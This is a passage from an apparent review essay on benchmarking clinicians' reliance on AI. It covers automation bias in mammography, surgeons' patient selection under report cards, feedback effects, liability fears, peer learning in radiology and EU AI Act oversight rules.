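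The result for missed cancers is slightly more encouraging. Radiologists recalled 27.2% of the cancers with low AI scores when reading unaided, 19.8% with marks on request and 12.3% with marks shown at once. Judging from the percentages, there were only nine such cancers, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Even when the marks were hidden, the radiologists could see immediately whether the AI rated the whole mammogram as low, intermediate or elevated suspicion, so the study did not test judging a mammogram before seeing the AI's assessment. A radiologist who sees "low" already has a reason to look less carefully, whether or not marks appear later. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to have the marks on request, and three of those seven would have liked the category hidden as well. Hiding both seems the better experiment to run next.

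### Which errors each approach can reach

Confidence signals and withholding can prevent commission errors, but only when something in the system indicates that the advice may be wrong. Neither would help with a cancer that the software leaves unmarked with high confidence. Judging first does not depend on the software detecting its own mistakes. A radiologist who has already recorded a suspicious mass would have to withdraw that finding to agree with the AI, and the hospital would have a record of the change. But judging first prevents an omission error only if the radiologist finds the cancer without the AI, and a radiologist who expects the AI to check afterwards may search less carefully.

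Benchmarking could help most with errors the AI makes with high confidence, because no signal warns clinicians about them. However, a radiologist sees too few cancers that the AI missed in a year for a personal report on them to be very informative.

Hospitals could report much sooner on how clinicians respond to the new safeguards. If clinicians record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's answer, a hospital can count within weeks how often each one drops that decision afterwards, or accepts advice marked with a red light. These counts do not show who was right, so they would be a poor basis for ranking clinicians, but they could help a colleague choose cases to discuss. To test whether personal reports help, investigators could give every clinician the same signals and randomly assign half to receive the reports as well.

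## How can personal scores and liability make care worse?

A trial of personal reports would also have to look for harm. Clinicians can raise their scores by avoiding difficult patients, and those who worry about blame may order unnecessary tests or follow AI advice they think is wrong. The evidence for these harms comes mostly from heart surgery, psychology experiments and mock juries, not from schemes that score clinicians on how they use AI.

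### Avoiding difficult patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, so in theory surgeons had nothing to gain by turning away the sickest patients.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, explain why surgeons might avoid sicker patients even when scores are adjusted for risk. Analysts can adjust only for what their data record, and a surgeon who has examined the patient usually knows more. Weaker surgeons can also make themselves harder to distinguish from better ones by choosing healthy patients, whose results probably depend less on the surgeon's skill. Even with fair adjustment, luck greatly affects scores when each surgeon performs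 few operations, and a couple of unlucky deaths can put a competent surgeon at the bottom of a public ranking. Luck would matter even more for a radiologist scored on three or four AI-missed cancers a year.

Suppose 100 patients need bypass surgery. Eighty are fairly healthy, and 2% of them die after the operation. The other 20 are very ill, and 10% of them die with surgery and 20% without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 3.6 patients die on average. If they turn away the sickest 20, 5.6 patients die, but the death rate after surgery falls from 3.6% to 2.0%. Risk adjustment would remove this apparent improvement only if the data captured how ill those 20 patients were.

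Researchers disagreed about whether report cards led surgeons to avoid sicker patients. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to place severely ill patients. But when Hannan's group (1994) and Peterson's group (1998) analysed patient records, they found dramatic improvements in the quality of care. Dranove and colleagues objected that such studies looked only at patients who had surgery. Deaths after surgery can fall even when deaths rise among all the patients who need it.

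To get around this, Dranove and colleagues followed older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, who entered hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons have little influence over who is in this group. The researchers then compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, and used patients' hospital care in the previous year to measure how ill they were.

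Relative to other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% less ill by this measure, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. The share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, but all of the increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients did not get more bypass surgery, and they got less angioplasty, the main alternative. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, from 5.5%. Deaths among them rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

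This is good evidence that surgeons selected patients, because it doesn't depend on what surgeons said about themselves. The evidence that patients suffered is somewhat weaker, because only two states had the report cards and something else that changed there could have contributed. However, the harm to sicker patients also appeared when Dranove and colleagues compared the two states with three neighbouring states alone. The study covers only the first few years, and Dranove and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that hospitals took steps to improve. Selecting patients also includes referring a difficult case to a better-equipped surgeon, and one effect was probably good for patients, since more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals.

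Keeping scores confidential removes much of the incentive to select patients strategically. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post on this research, argues that report cards affect patient selection and improve quality only when they are public. The claim about quality looks too strong, because audit and feedback reports go to the clinicians measured, and in the Cochrane trials they usually improved practice a little. Baltzer's proposal, as the published summaries describe it, does not call for publishing anyone's results.

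Radiologists have less opportunity than surgeons to choose their patients, but those who pick scans from a shared list could leave the difficult ones to a colleague. A department that scores radiologists individually should probably assign scans automatically to prevent this.

### Gaming a detection rate

The adenoma detection rate counts only the first adenoma found in each patient, so an endoscopist who cares only about the score could find one, hurry through the rest of the bowel and miss others without lowering their rate.

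The English trial by Catlow and colleagues counted up to five polyps per patient, which gives endoscopists less reason to stop looking after the first. With feedback, the unadjusted count and the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp rose by the same proportion, so the number found per colonoscopy with any polyps hardly changed. This suggests that feedback did not make endoscopists more likely to stop after the first polyp. But a polyp count can reward endoscopists for removing harmless polyps, whereas a pathologist has to confirm an adenoma. Counting adenomas per colonoscopy would address both problems, but the scores would have to wait for laboratory results.

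Clinicians could also game scores for reliance on AI. If a hospital counts how often radiologists abandon a provisional reading after seeing the AI's answer, radiologists can record a vague reading or look at the AI's answer first. Software can stop them from looking first by hiding the AI's output until they have entered a definite category, but it can't do much about a radiologist who enters a category without really examining the image.

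### Feedback that lowers performance

Some clinicians who would never game a score might still do worse after seeing it. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results on feedback, with 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about two-thirds of those without feedback. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse.

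Chance alone could not produce so many negative results. Each result was based on about 39 observations on average. If feedback always improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, and every experiment split 39 people evenly between feedback and no feedback, chance would produce a decline in roughly one experiment in ten. Kluger and DeNisi also found that the difference between favourable and unfavourable feedback did not account for the declines, so a hospital could not avoid them by giving only favourable feedback.

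Their explanation is that feedback changes what people pay attention to, and that it helps more when it directs attention to the task than to the self. A radiologist might learn that they accepted the software's "benign" label on four masses with irregular edges, all of which were cancer. This feedback is about the task and shows them what to check next time. A message that they rank 38th out of 40 readers is about them, and they may spend the next session worrying about their standing or dismiss the ranking as nonsense.

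This is hard to reconcile with the Cochrane review, in which comparing clinicians with top-performing peers was associated with larger improvements. The kind of task may explain the difference. Most of the Cochrane trials concerned prescribing or test ordering, which doctors already know how to change, so a comparison with better colleagues may supply the motive they lack. It cannot teach a radiologist to see what the software misses. Neither review tested this explanation, but if it is right, peer comparison would reduce automation bias less than the Cochrane findings suggest.

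Clinical feedback seems to backfire less often than feedback in general. Practice stayed the same or got worse in about a quarter of the Cochrane results, while performance fell in more than a third of Kluger and DeNisi's. A hospital can reduce the risk further by sending the cases along with the score, so that the radiologist has something to study besides their own ranking.

### Defensive practice

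Radiologists rightly recall many women for more tests who turn out to be healthy, because a missed cancer may be fatal, while a recall causes a healthy woman some anxiety and inconvenience. The practice becomes defensive when radiologists decide whom to recall based on the penalty they could face rather than the harm to the patient.

The standard theory of detecting signals shows how penalties set the direction. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, give a general formula for the best threshold. For a radiologist who wants to keep the expected penalty as low as possible, it amounts to this:

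recall if the chance of cancer is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Here *F* is the penalty for an unnecessary recall and *M* is the penalty for a missed cancer. Suppose a missed cancer is 50 times as bad for patients as an unnecessary recall. That figure and the others in the table are invented, but they show how the threshold moves.

| What the radiologist responds to | Penalty for a missed cancer (*M*) | Penalty for an unnecessary recall (*F*) | Recalls if the chance of cancer is above |
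| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to patients | 50 | 1 | 2.0% |
| A score that punishes missed cancers | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| A score that punishes recalls | 50 | 5 | 9.1% |
| Fear of blame, when the AI has marked the area | 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Fear of blame, when the AI has marked nothing | 25 | 1 | 3.8% |

If 1,000 women each have a 1% chance of cancer, a radiologist who weighs only the harm to patients would not recall them. One whose score falls with each missed cancer would recall them all, finding 10 cancers and alarming 990 healthy women. If finding one cancer is worth 50 unnecessary recalls, finding 10 justifies only 500, so these recalls do more harm than good. If a department penalized recalls instead, its radiologists would recall too few women, sending home even those with an 8% chance of cancer.

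Fear of blame for overriding the AI affects radiologists differently, because the penalty for missing a cancer depends on whether the AI marked it. If the AI marked the cancer and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the record shows the dismissal, so the table doubles the penalty. If the AI missed the cancer too, the radiologist can cite that in their defense, so the table halves the penalty. A radiologist who responds to these penalties recalls too many women when the AI has marked something and too few when it hasn't.

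A radiologist who is not complacent may still show automation bias if overriding the AI is riskier than following it. More checking would not help, because the bias affects what the radiologist decides to do after checking. An accountability scheme that makes overriding the AI riskier could therefore produce the errors it was supposed to prevent.

There is some evidence that clinicians think this way. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists followed the AI's wrong results more often when they expected those results to stay on file. The psychiatrists and other doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if their assessment differed from the AI's. Clinicians in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* feared lawsuits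 for responding too slowly, or not at all, to a model's warning. One thought the liability would be smaller if a whole care team could see the warning. Only the X-ray experiment measured what clinicians did, while the other two studies report what they feared.

A department can limit the damage by counting both kinds of error and weighting them roughly as patients would. It should also treat a missed cancer as equally serious whether or not the AI marked it. Reviewers may find this hard, because a marked cancer looks obvious afterwards.

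### What mock jurors think of overriding AI

Radiologists who expect to be blamed for disagreeing with AI may well be right. Bernstein led an experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, in which more than 1,300 people considered malpractice claims. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), people blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Bernstein warned that this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the abnormality without AI.

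The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow matters. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the case that 282 mock jurors read. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient then receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for anyone with a bleed, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

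Half the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of these 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan without AI first and then again with it. Of these 140 jurors, 74 (52.9%) sided with the patient, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0002). Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) says jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist after a single reading, but the counts give 41%.

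The outcome was equally bad in both versions, so the jurors must have given the radiologist credit for the decision process. This is encouraging for hospitals that want clinicians to judge first, because the habit that keeps radiologists from anchoring on the AI's answer may also protect them in court. But the habit takes more time, and more than half of the jurors still found against the radiologist who had looked twice.

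Showing jurors the AI's error rates also reduced the blame in the earlier experiment, according to Penn State Health News. If only one in twenty of a system's flags marks a real abnormality, a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right, but a juror who sees only the one disastrous case cannot know this without the error rates. A department that reviews its radiologists' overrides should have the same figures.

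Mock jurors in other research have been more lenient towards doctors who use AI. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that Tobia and colleagues found jurors surprisingly favourable to the use of AI in precision medicine. The two sets of experiments are reasonably consistent, since in both, a doctor is legally safer agreeing with the AI. This is good for patients when the AI is right, but Baird, one of the investigators, told Penn State Health News that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests when it is wrong.

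Reading a description of a case is much easier than sitting through a trial, and most claims settle before trial. Nobody knows whether reading the images twice would protect a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality (AJMC, 2026), which is the situation where benchmarking is supposed to help most.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may absorb the legal risks of AI, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Usually, the software makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or overrides it. Guidance in England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. But the clinician did not build the system, often cannot tell how it reached its answer, and may not know,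 for example, that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups.

Lawton and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars. In many Tesla collisions, they write, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. That was too late for any driver to do anything useful, but under British law the driver would probably still be liable.

In their account of English law, clinicians are the easiest people to sue. A patient who brings a product liability claim against the software company has to identify and prove a defect, which is expensive when nobody can see inside the system. Software sold without hardware also does not seem to count as a product under the 1987 Act that governs such claims. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the clinician's employer has the money to pay. The clinician can in principle ask the software company to contribute, but its contract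 may exclude this.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, an article on moral responsibility, argues that a lawsuit damages a clinician professionally and personally even when the employer pays the patient's compensation, and that it leaves the software company with little reason to make its system safer than profit requires. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in serious errors can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Learning from the mistake often helps them recover, but when the error occurs inside an opaque system, they may learn only to switch it off, which also harms patients if the system is better than the clinicians.

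These arguments are about what the law allows, not how many lawsuits there have been, and the details are specific to England and Wales. Lawton and colleagues discuss an insurance scheme in which clinicians and software companies would share the risk, though it was only a proposal when they wrote. They also suggest that a diabetes system could predict what would happen under each treatment instead of recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient would discuss the predictions. The doctor would then understand the decision they were making and have less reason to object to being held responsible for it.

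### The "superhuman burden"

Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025), writing in *JAMA Health Forum*, focus more on the demands on doctors than on who can sue. According to a summary of their argument in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, health care organisations expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors, but also to work out for themselves when to overrule it. To avoid blame whether they follow the advice or overrule it, doctors would have to know when it is right, and the doctors Myers describes complain that they don't. Patil and colleagues fear that the extra work and worry will lead to burnout, and so to more errors.

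A benchmark could easily make care worse by requiring clinicians never to follow wrong AI advice and never to reject correct advice. In the trial by Guo and colleagues, most of the AI errors that pathologists missed were in cases they had also got wrong unaided. A standard that required them to catch every error would have penalized them for cases that were too hard for them. A fairer standard is what comparable clinicians achieve on the same cases.

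### Do observers give users too much of the blame?

A manager who reviews an error may also misjudge how much the clinician contributed to it. Douer and Meyer tested this with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair classified items from an imaginary factory as intact or defective, based on the height of a rectangle on a screen and a red or green light from an alert system. The other sat behind and watched. Each pair used two alert systems. The better one caught 87% of defects and wrongly flagged 13% of intact items. The poorer one caught 69% and wrongly flagged 31%, which made it about as good as the student alone.

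Douer and Meyer measure a user's responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the user's decisions that remains once the system's output is known:

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

*X* is the user's decision, *Y* is the system's output, and *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Responsibility is 0 for a user who always does what the light indicates, because anyone who sees the light can predict the decision, and 1 for a user who ignores the light.

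| | Better system | Poorer system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility if the user relied on the system optimally | 12% | 69% |
| Responsibility calculated from what users did | 49% | 81% |
| Users' rating of their own responsibility (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Observers' rating of the user's responsibility (1 to 7) | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Observers saw less difference between the two systems than users did. They rated users of the better system as somewhat more responsible than those users rated themselves, which fits Douer and Meyer's warning that managers may blame people who were right to trust a superior system. But the evidence is thin. Douer and Meyer concluded that the results with the better system did not support their prediction that observers would overrate users' responsibility. The users had also interfered far more than they should have, so the observers' higher rating may have been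 more accurate. In an earlier study by the same researchers, set in a factory control room, which is closer to a hospital setting, managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the researchers' model justified.

People also seem to blame a person more readily than a machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants tended to blame the human more than the AI even when both had made the same decision. They attributed much less to the user when the scenario included the system's developer. A hospital's review form could therefore list questions about what the software, its settings and the workload contributed before questions about the clinician.

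*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that people held a hospital more responsible for an adverse event when AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone. They also said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. These reactions were weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to keep doctors involved, but also an incentive to make them only look involved. For example, having a doctor countersign forty recommendations an hour may reassure the public and protect the hospital without making patients safer.

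### Why someone still has to answer

Clinicians should still be individually accountable. A patient who has been harmed needs someone who can explain what happened and apologise, and software cannot fill that role. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* notes that patients trust physicians to act in their interests and expect them to be able to address concerns about the AI. Professional regulators can also stop a dangerous doctor from practising, while *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that no comparable system exists for software companies. If hospitals took accountability away from clinicians before anything replaced it, patients would have less protection than they do now.

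Clinicians often know things that the AI does not, such as the patient's history in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. A doctor may also know what the patient wants, or that the patient has stopped taking a drug that is still on the record. If nobody holds doctors accountable for using that knowledge, there is less reason to have a doctor in the process.

It seems unfair to hold clinicians accountable for things they could not have known or changed. It may also be ineffective, since telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made no detectable difference to their accuracy in Liu and Wu's experiment. Suppose a system recommends insulin, and a doctor decides against it because the patient lives alone and cannot see well enough to inject safely. It is reasonable to ask the doctor to explain that decision, and the doctor has a good answer even if the patient's diabetes later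 gets worse. A doctor who approved the insulin without asking how the patient would inject it could not justify that decision as well, even if the AI recommended it and nothing went wrong.

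## What must a hospital provide for such a scheme to work?

A benchmarking scheme depends on decisions that belong to the hospital rather than the radiologist, such as the length of the working day and the threshold at which the software marks a suspicious area. The table sorts six conditions by the evidence for them. "Tested" means that randomised trials included the condition, "inferred" means that the support comes from other settings or from reasoning, and "advised" means that experts recommend it without data. Nobody appears to have tested any of the six in a scheme that scores clinicians on their use of AI.

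| What the hospital provides | Status | Main support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to check | Inferred | Endoscopists who received feedback did not lengthen their examinations |
| Records of the AI's output, the clinician's first opinion and the final decision | Inferred | Nobody can measure reliance without them |
| Follow-up that establishes the true diagnosis | Inferred | Nobody can calculate an error-catch rate without it |
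| Feedback kept apart from discipline and pay | Inferred | Radiologists discussed more errors after one department stopped scoring them |
| A trusted colleague to discuss results with | Tested, but only as part of larger packages | Feedback trials with a local champion tended to find larger effects |
| Authority to change or withdraw the AI | Advised | Expert opinion |

### Time, records and follow-up

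People are especially likely to rely too much on automation when they are rushed or overloaded, according to a brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Hospitals often introduce AI to save effort, and part of the saving may come from clinicians looking less carefully.

How much time checking takes depends on the task. Ten extra seconds on each of 5,000 mammograms a year add up to about 14 hours, which a department could probably find. Notes take longer to check. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would need an hour and a half a day. If the schedule has no room for that, the doctor will sign some notes unread, and monthly scoring will record the lapses without preventing them.

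A hospital can also free up staff time by having the AI produce less text. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted replies to patients' messages. They used about a fifth of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had a lot of text to look at for no benefit.

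The researchers in New York worked from audit logs, which the hospital's record system keeps automatically. These logs can show that a doctor used a draft, but not what the doctor would have written without it. To measure reliance, a hospital has to record the clinician's opinion before the AI's output appears. It also has to save the output, software version and settings, because a later version may give a different answer for the same scan.

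The true diagnosis is harder to obtain. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, a pilot study in radiology, describes comparing a report with the patient's eventual outcome as the definitive check, but one that is too slow and labour-intensive to use across the whole specialty. Departments usually check whether a second radiologist agrees instead. This is a poor way to detect over-reliance, because the second radiologist may have seen the same AI output and made the same mistake. The true diagnosis is easier to obtain in breast screening than in most fields, because pathologists examine the biopsies and programmes can trace many of the cancers that appear later. A hospital without comparable follow-up should not calculate personal error-catch rates.

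### Authority over the AI

Sometimes the software is at fault, and then feedback to clinicians is the wrong remedy. In the earlier example, the radiologist catches half of the 10% of cancers that the AI misses. If the hospital raised the software's threshold to reduce false prompts and the AI started to miss 20%, the radiologist would have to catch 75% of the AI's misses to keep the number of missed cancers the same. No feedback scheme is likely to achieve that, but a manager could restore the old threshold in an afternoon.

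Clinicians therefore need someone to report faults to, and that person needs the power to act. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, which names four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* similarly argues that clinicians must be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of a decision involving AI. *Beyond Automation* adds that hospitals should set up ways to escalate concerns. These are opinions, but they hardly need a trial to support them, because radiologists have little reason to report a fault if nothing happened when a colleague reported one.

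### RADPEER and peer learning

Radiology has long experience of scoring individuals. The American College of Radiology introduced a scoring system called RADPEER in 2002. According to the College's *RADPEER* page, a radiologist reading a new scan often also looks at the patient's earlier scan, and can score a colleague's report on the earlier scan. On the four-point scale used for many years, 1 meant agreement and 2 to 4 meant increasingly serious disagreement. Departments could use these scores to calculate an error rate for each radiologist.

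Larson, Broder and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* that, after nearly 20 years of score-based review, nobody had shown that it validly measured radiologists' performance or meaningfully affected it.

Reviewers do not agree on the scores. Health Imaging reported a study in which Leila Bender's team at the University of Washington asked 21 radiologists to score the same 25 cases, all taken from the hospital's file of known discrepancies. Their agreement was little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 20 of the cases, they disagreed about whether there had been a discrepancy at all. A radiologist's error rate would have depended heavily on who reviewed the reports.

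Random samples also contain few serious errors. The *CAR Peer Learning Guide* (Torres, Costa and colleagues, 2022), written for the Canadian Association of Radiologists, describes a study in which reviewers found 44 minor discrepancies and no significant ones in 1,690 randomly selected cases. In 190 cases that were not randomly selected, they found 130 significant or major discrepancies. The gap arises partly because people tend to submit a case when they have already noticed something wrong. The figures can therefore guide a search for instructive cases, but they do not measure how often radiologists make mistakes.

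In the workstation pilot, reviewers found no discrepancies in 385 mammograms, but a check of this size provides almost no evidence of vigilance. If the AI misses 3.5 cancers in every 5,000 mammograms, a radiologist who never caught any of them would still pass a random check of 385 about three times in four, even if the reviewer made no mistakes.

Radiologists also had a low opinion of the system. In a survey that Torres and colleagues cite, only 246 of 1,240 said peer review had changed how they practised. Another study found that radiologists were more likely to report a colleague's discrepancy in the weeks after a colleague had reported one of theirs.

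#### What replaced the scores

Many departments have since moved to peer learning, in which radiologists discuss errors without scoring one another. It usually works like this:

1. A radiologist submits a case that others could learn from. It may be an error, a near miss or a "great call", where someone spotted what most people would have missed.
2. The radiologist who wrote the original report receives private feedback.
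3. A coordinator removes the names and presents the most useful cases at a regular meeting.
4. If the same problem keeps coming up, the department changes something, such as a scanning protocol or a report template.

*Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* (Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues, 2018) compared a department before and after it made this change. The number of radiologists taking part each month rose from 5.0 to 35.2. Monthly submissions went from 3 discrepancies to 36 learning opportunities, and the number of improvement projects rose from 5 to 61.

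These are large changes in activity, but the study had no control group and did not report whether radiologists went on to miss fewer abnormalities. So peer learning, like RADPEER, has not been shown to improve accuracy. The case for peer learning is that people use it, and errors have to reach the meeting before anyone can learn from them.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine* suggests adapting peer review to decisions that a physician and an AI system make together. In a screening unit, the coordinator could show the team the mammogram, the reader's first opinion, the AI's output and the biopsy result. If a reader caught a cancer that the software had not marked, the catch would count as a "great call". Reviewing such cases would teach the team what the software tends to miss.

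But peer learning omits the personal benchmark at the core of Baltzer's proposal, and the Cochrane review found larger effects when feedback described the individual. A unit could use both peer learning and personal scores, with the scores coming only from test sets. Test sets have known answers, so the scores would not depend on which colleague did the reviewing.

### Keeping feedback apart from discipline

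Hospitals still have to deal with the occasional unsafe clinician. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) describes how a children's hospital at Stanford separated this task from learning from cases. Twelve specialty committees review cases for what the hospital could do better, without attributing anything to an individual. If a committee finds a concern about one clinician's competence or behaviour, it refers the concern to a separate group and continues reviewing the rest of the case.

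The committees reviewed an average of 207 cases a year, while the separate groups handled about ten. By these counts, roughly 95% of the reviews were about the system, not the 99.5% printed in the paper. Staff who served on the committees rated the new process 4.2 out of 5 for being non-punitive. No one else was surveyed, and the clinicians whose cases were reviewed might have rated it lower.

Separation matters because hospitals depend on staff to disclose errors. According to ACR's *Peer Learning Resources* page, fear of punishment can keep even minor errors and near misses hidden. Psychologists use the term psychological safety for the shared belief that people can admit a mistake or ask for help without punishment or humiliation. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied nursing teams at two hospitals and expected the better-led teams to make fewer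 medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She attributed this to nurses in those teams being more willing to report and discuss errors.

Her study was small and correlational, but it should worry anyone who plans to benchmark clinicians on self-reported errors, because the most honest team could come last. For the same reason, a rise in reported errors after a scheme begins may be a good sign, as it probably was in Sharpe's department.

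Openness matters even more with AI, because software can log that a radiologist withdrew a suspicious finding, but only the radiologist can explain why. The AI's result may have prompted a second look that revealed a harmless cyst, or the radiologist may have had 60 mammograms left to read and accepted the result under pressure. The hospital would want to respond very differently to these explanations, but a radiologist who expects a reprimand will not give the second one.

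None of this requires a hospital to tolerate reckless behaviour. Torres and colleagues recommend a "just culture", which distinguishes human error from at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. Missing a faint cancer after examining the mammogram properly is human error. Skipping the first reading because the list is too long is at-risk behaviour, and the hospital should examine the workload as well as the reader's conduct. Signing off mammograms without opening them is reckless, and a patient would reasonably expect someone to stop it.

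Clinicians remain accountable under such an arrangement because they still expect to explain their decisions to a colleague, but they no longer fear that the explanation will appear in a pay review. Before the scheme begins, the hospital must state accurately and in writing who can see the records. In the same survey in which few radiologists said that peer review had changed how they practised, 65% worried that lawyers could obtain the data. Local law determines whether lawyers can do so, so a hospital should check it before promising confidentiality.

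### The case against relying on vigilance

Some researchers think this effort is going into the wrong safeguard. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human vigilance is too unreliable to make AI safe. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because people who rarely see an error stop looking for one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people also defer more when an answer is hard to verify, so vigilance tends to weaken in the cases where a second opinion would be most valuable.

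Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Clinician in the loop*, published in *The BMJ*. They describe an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but the AI flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the AI's verdict could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means extra paperwork, a worried patient, and liability if the AI turns out to be right. They object that regulators treat this doctor as the final guarantee of the system's safety, and that responsibility is shifting from developers to doctors. Benchmarking would add to the pressure by scoring the doctor personally, and it would not make the scan easier to read.

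The objection is even stronger when AI is reliably better than physicians at a task. Medical Economics, citing a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, reports that adding a physician then tends to make the results worse. The lung pathology results from Guo and colleagues fit this pattern. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex reasoning tasks, language models alone can beat clinicians who use them, although such tasks are only part of clinical work.

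Human review clearly does work for some kinds of error. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those errors were common, and a reader can often see that a sentence makes no sense. An AI's failure to mark a cancer is an omission, and the same paper warns that omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to notice something that is not there.

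The critics propose several alternatives:

- Better design. Adler-Milstein and colleagues do not want to abandon human checking, and suggest designing systems that make it more effective.
- Narrower roles. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price would give clinicians clear and limited oversight duties for now, with training and institutional support. In the long run, he wants regulators to evaluate AI as an independent tool that can work safely without constant supervision, particularly where there are few doctors.
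- Institutional responsibility. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* viewpoint, want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI. They would also give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems.
- Surveillance of the product. The report of a summit organised by the journal *JAMA* called for shared responsibility and for tracking AI tools after release much as regulators track drugs, as Stanford Medicine (2025) reports.

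The objection is sound against any hospital that relies mainly on vigilance, but it is weaker against measurement. A hospital that counts on radiologists to catch the AI's misses ought to know whether they catch 70% of them or 10%, because at 10% it needs a different safeguard. It could learn this from the team's error-catch rate, without ranking individuals.

### What laws and guidance require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* explains that both the companies that provide high-risk systems and the organisations that use them must appoint qualified people who can monitor the system, interpret its output and intervene. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that these overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires hospitals to give overseers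 the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system operates.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, giving hospitals more time to comply than they expected. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk AI in medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, and those for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) adds that organisations must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a sufficient level.

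The eventual requirements for medical devices could also be lighter. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reported in May that negotiators had agreed to limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already has similar ones. The human oversight requirement will probably remain, because medical device law has no specific equivalent.

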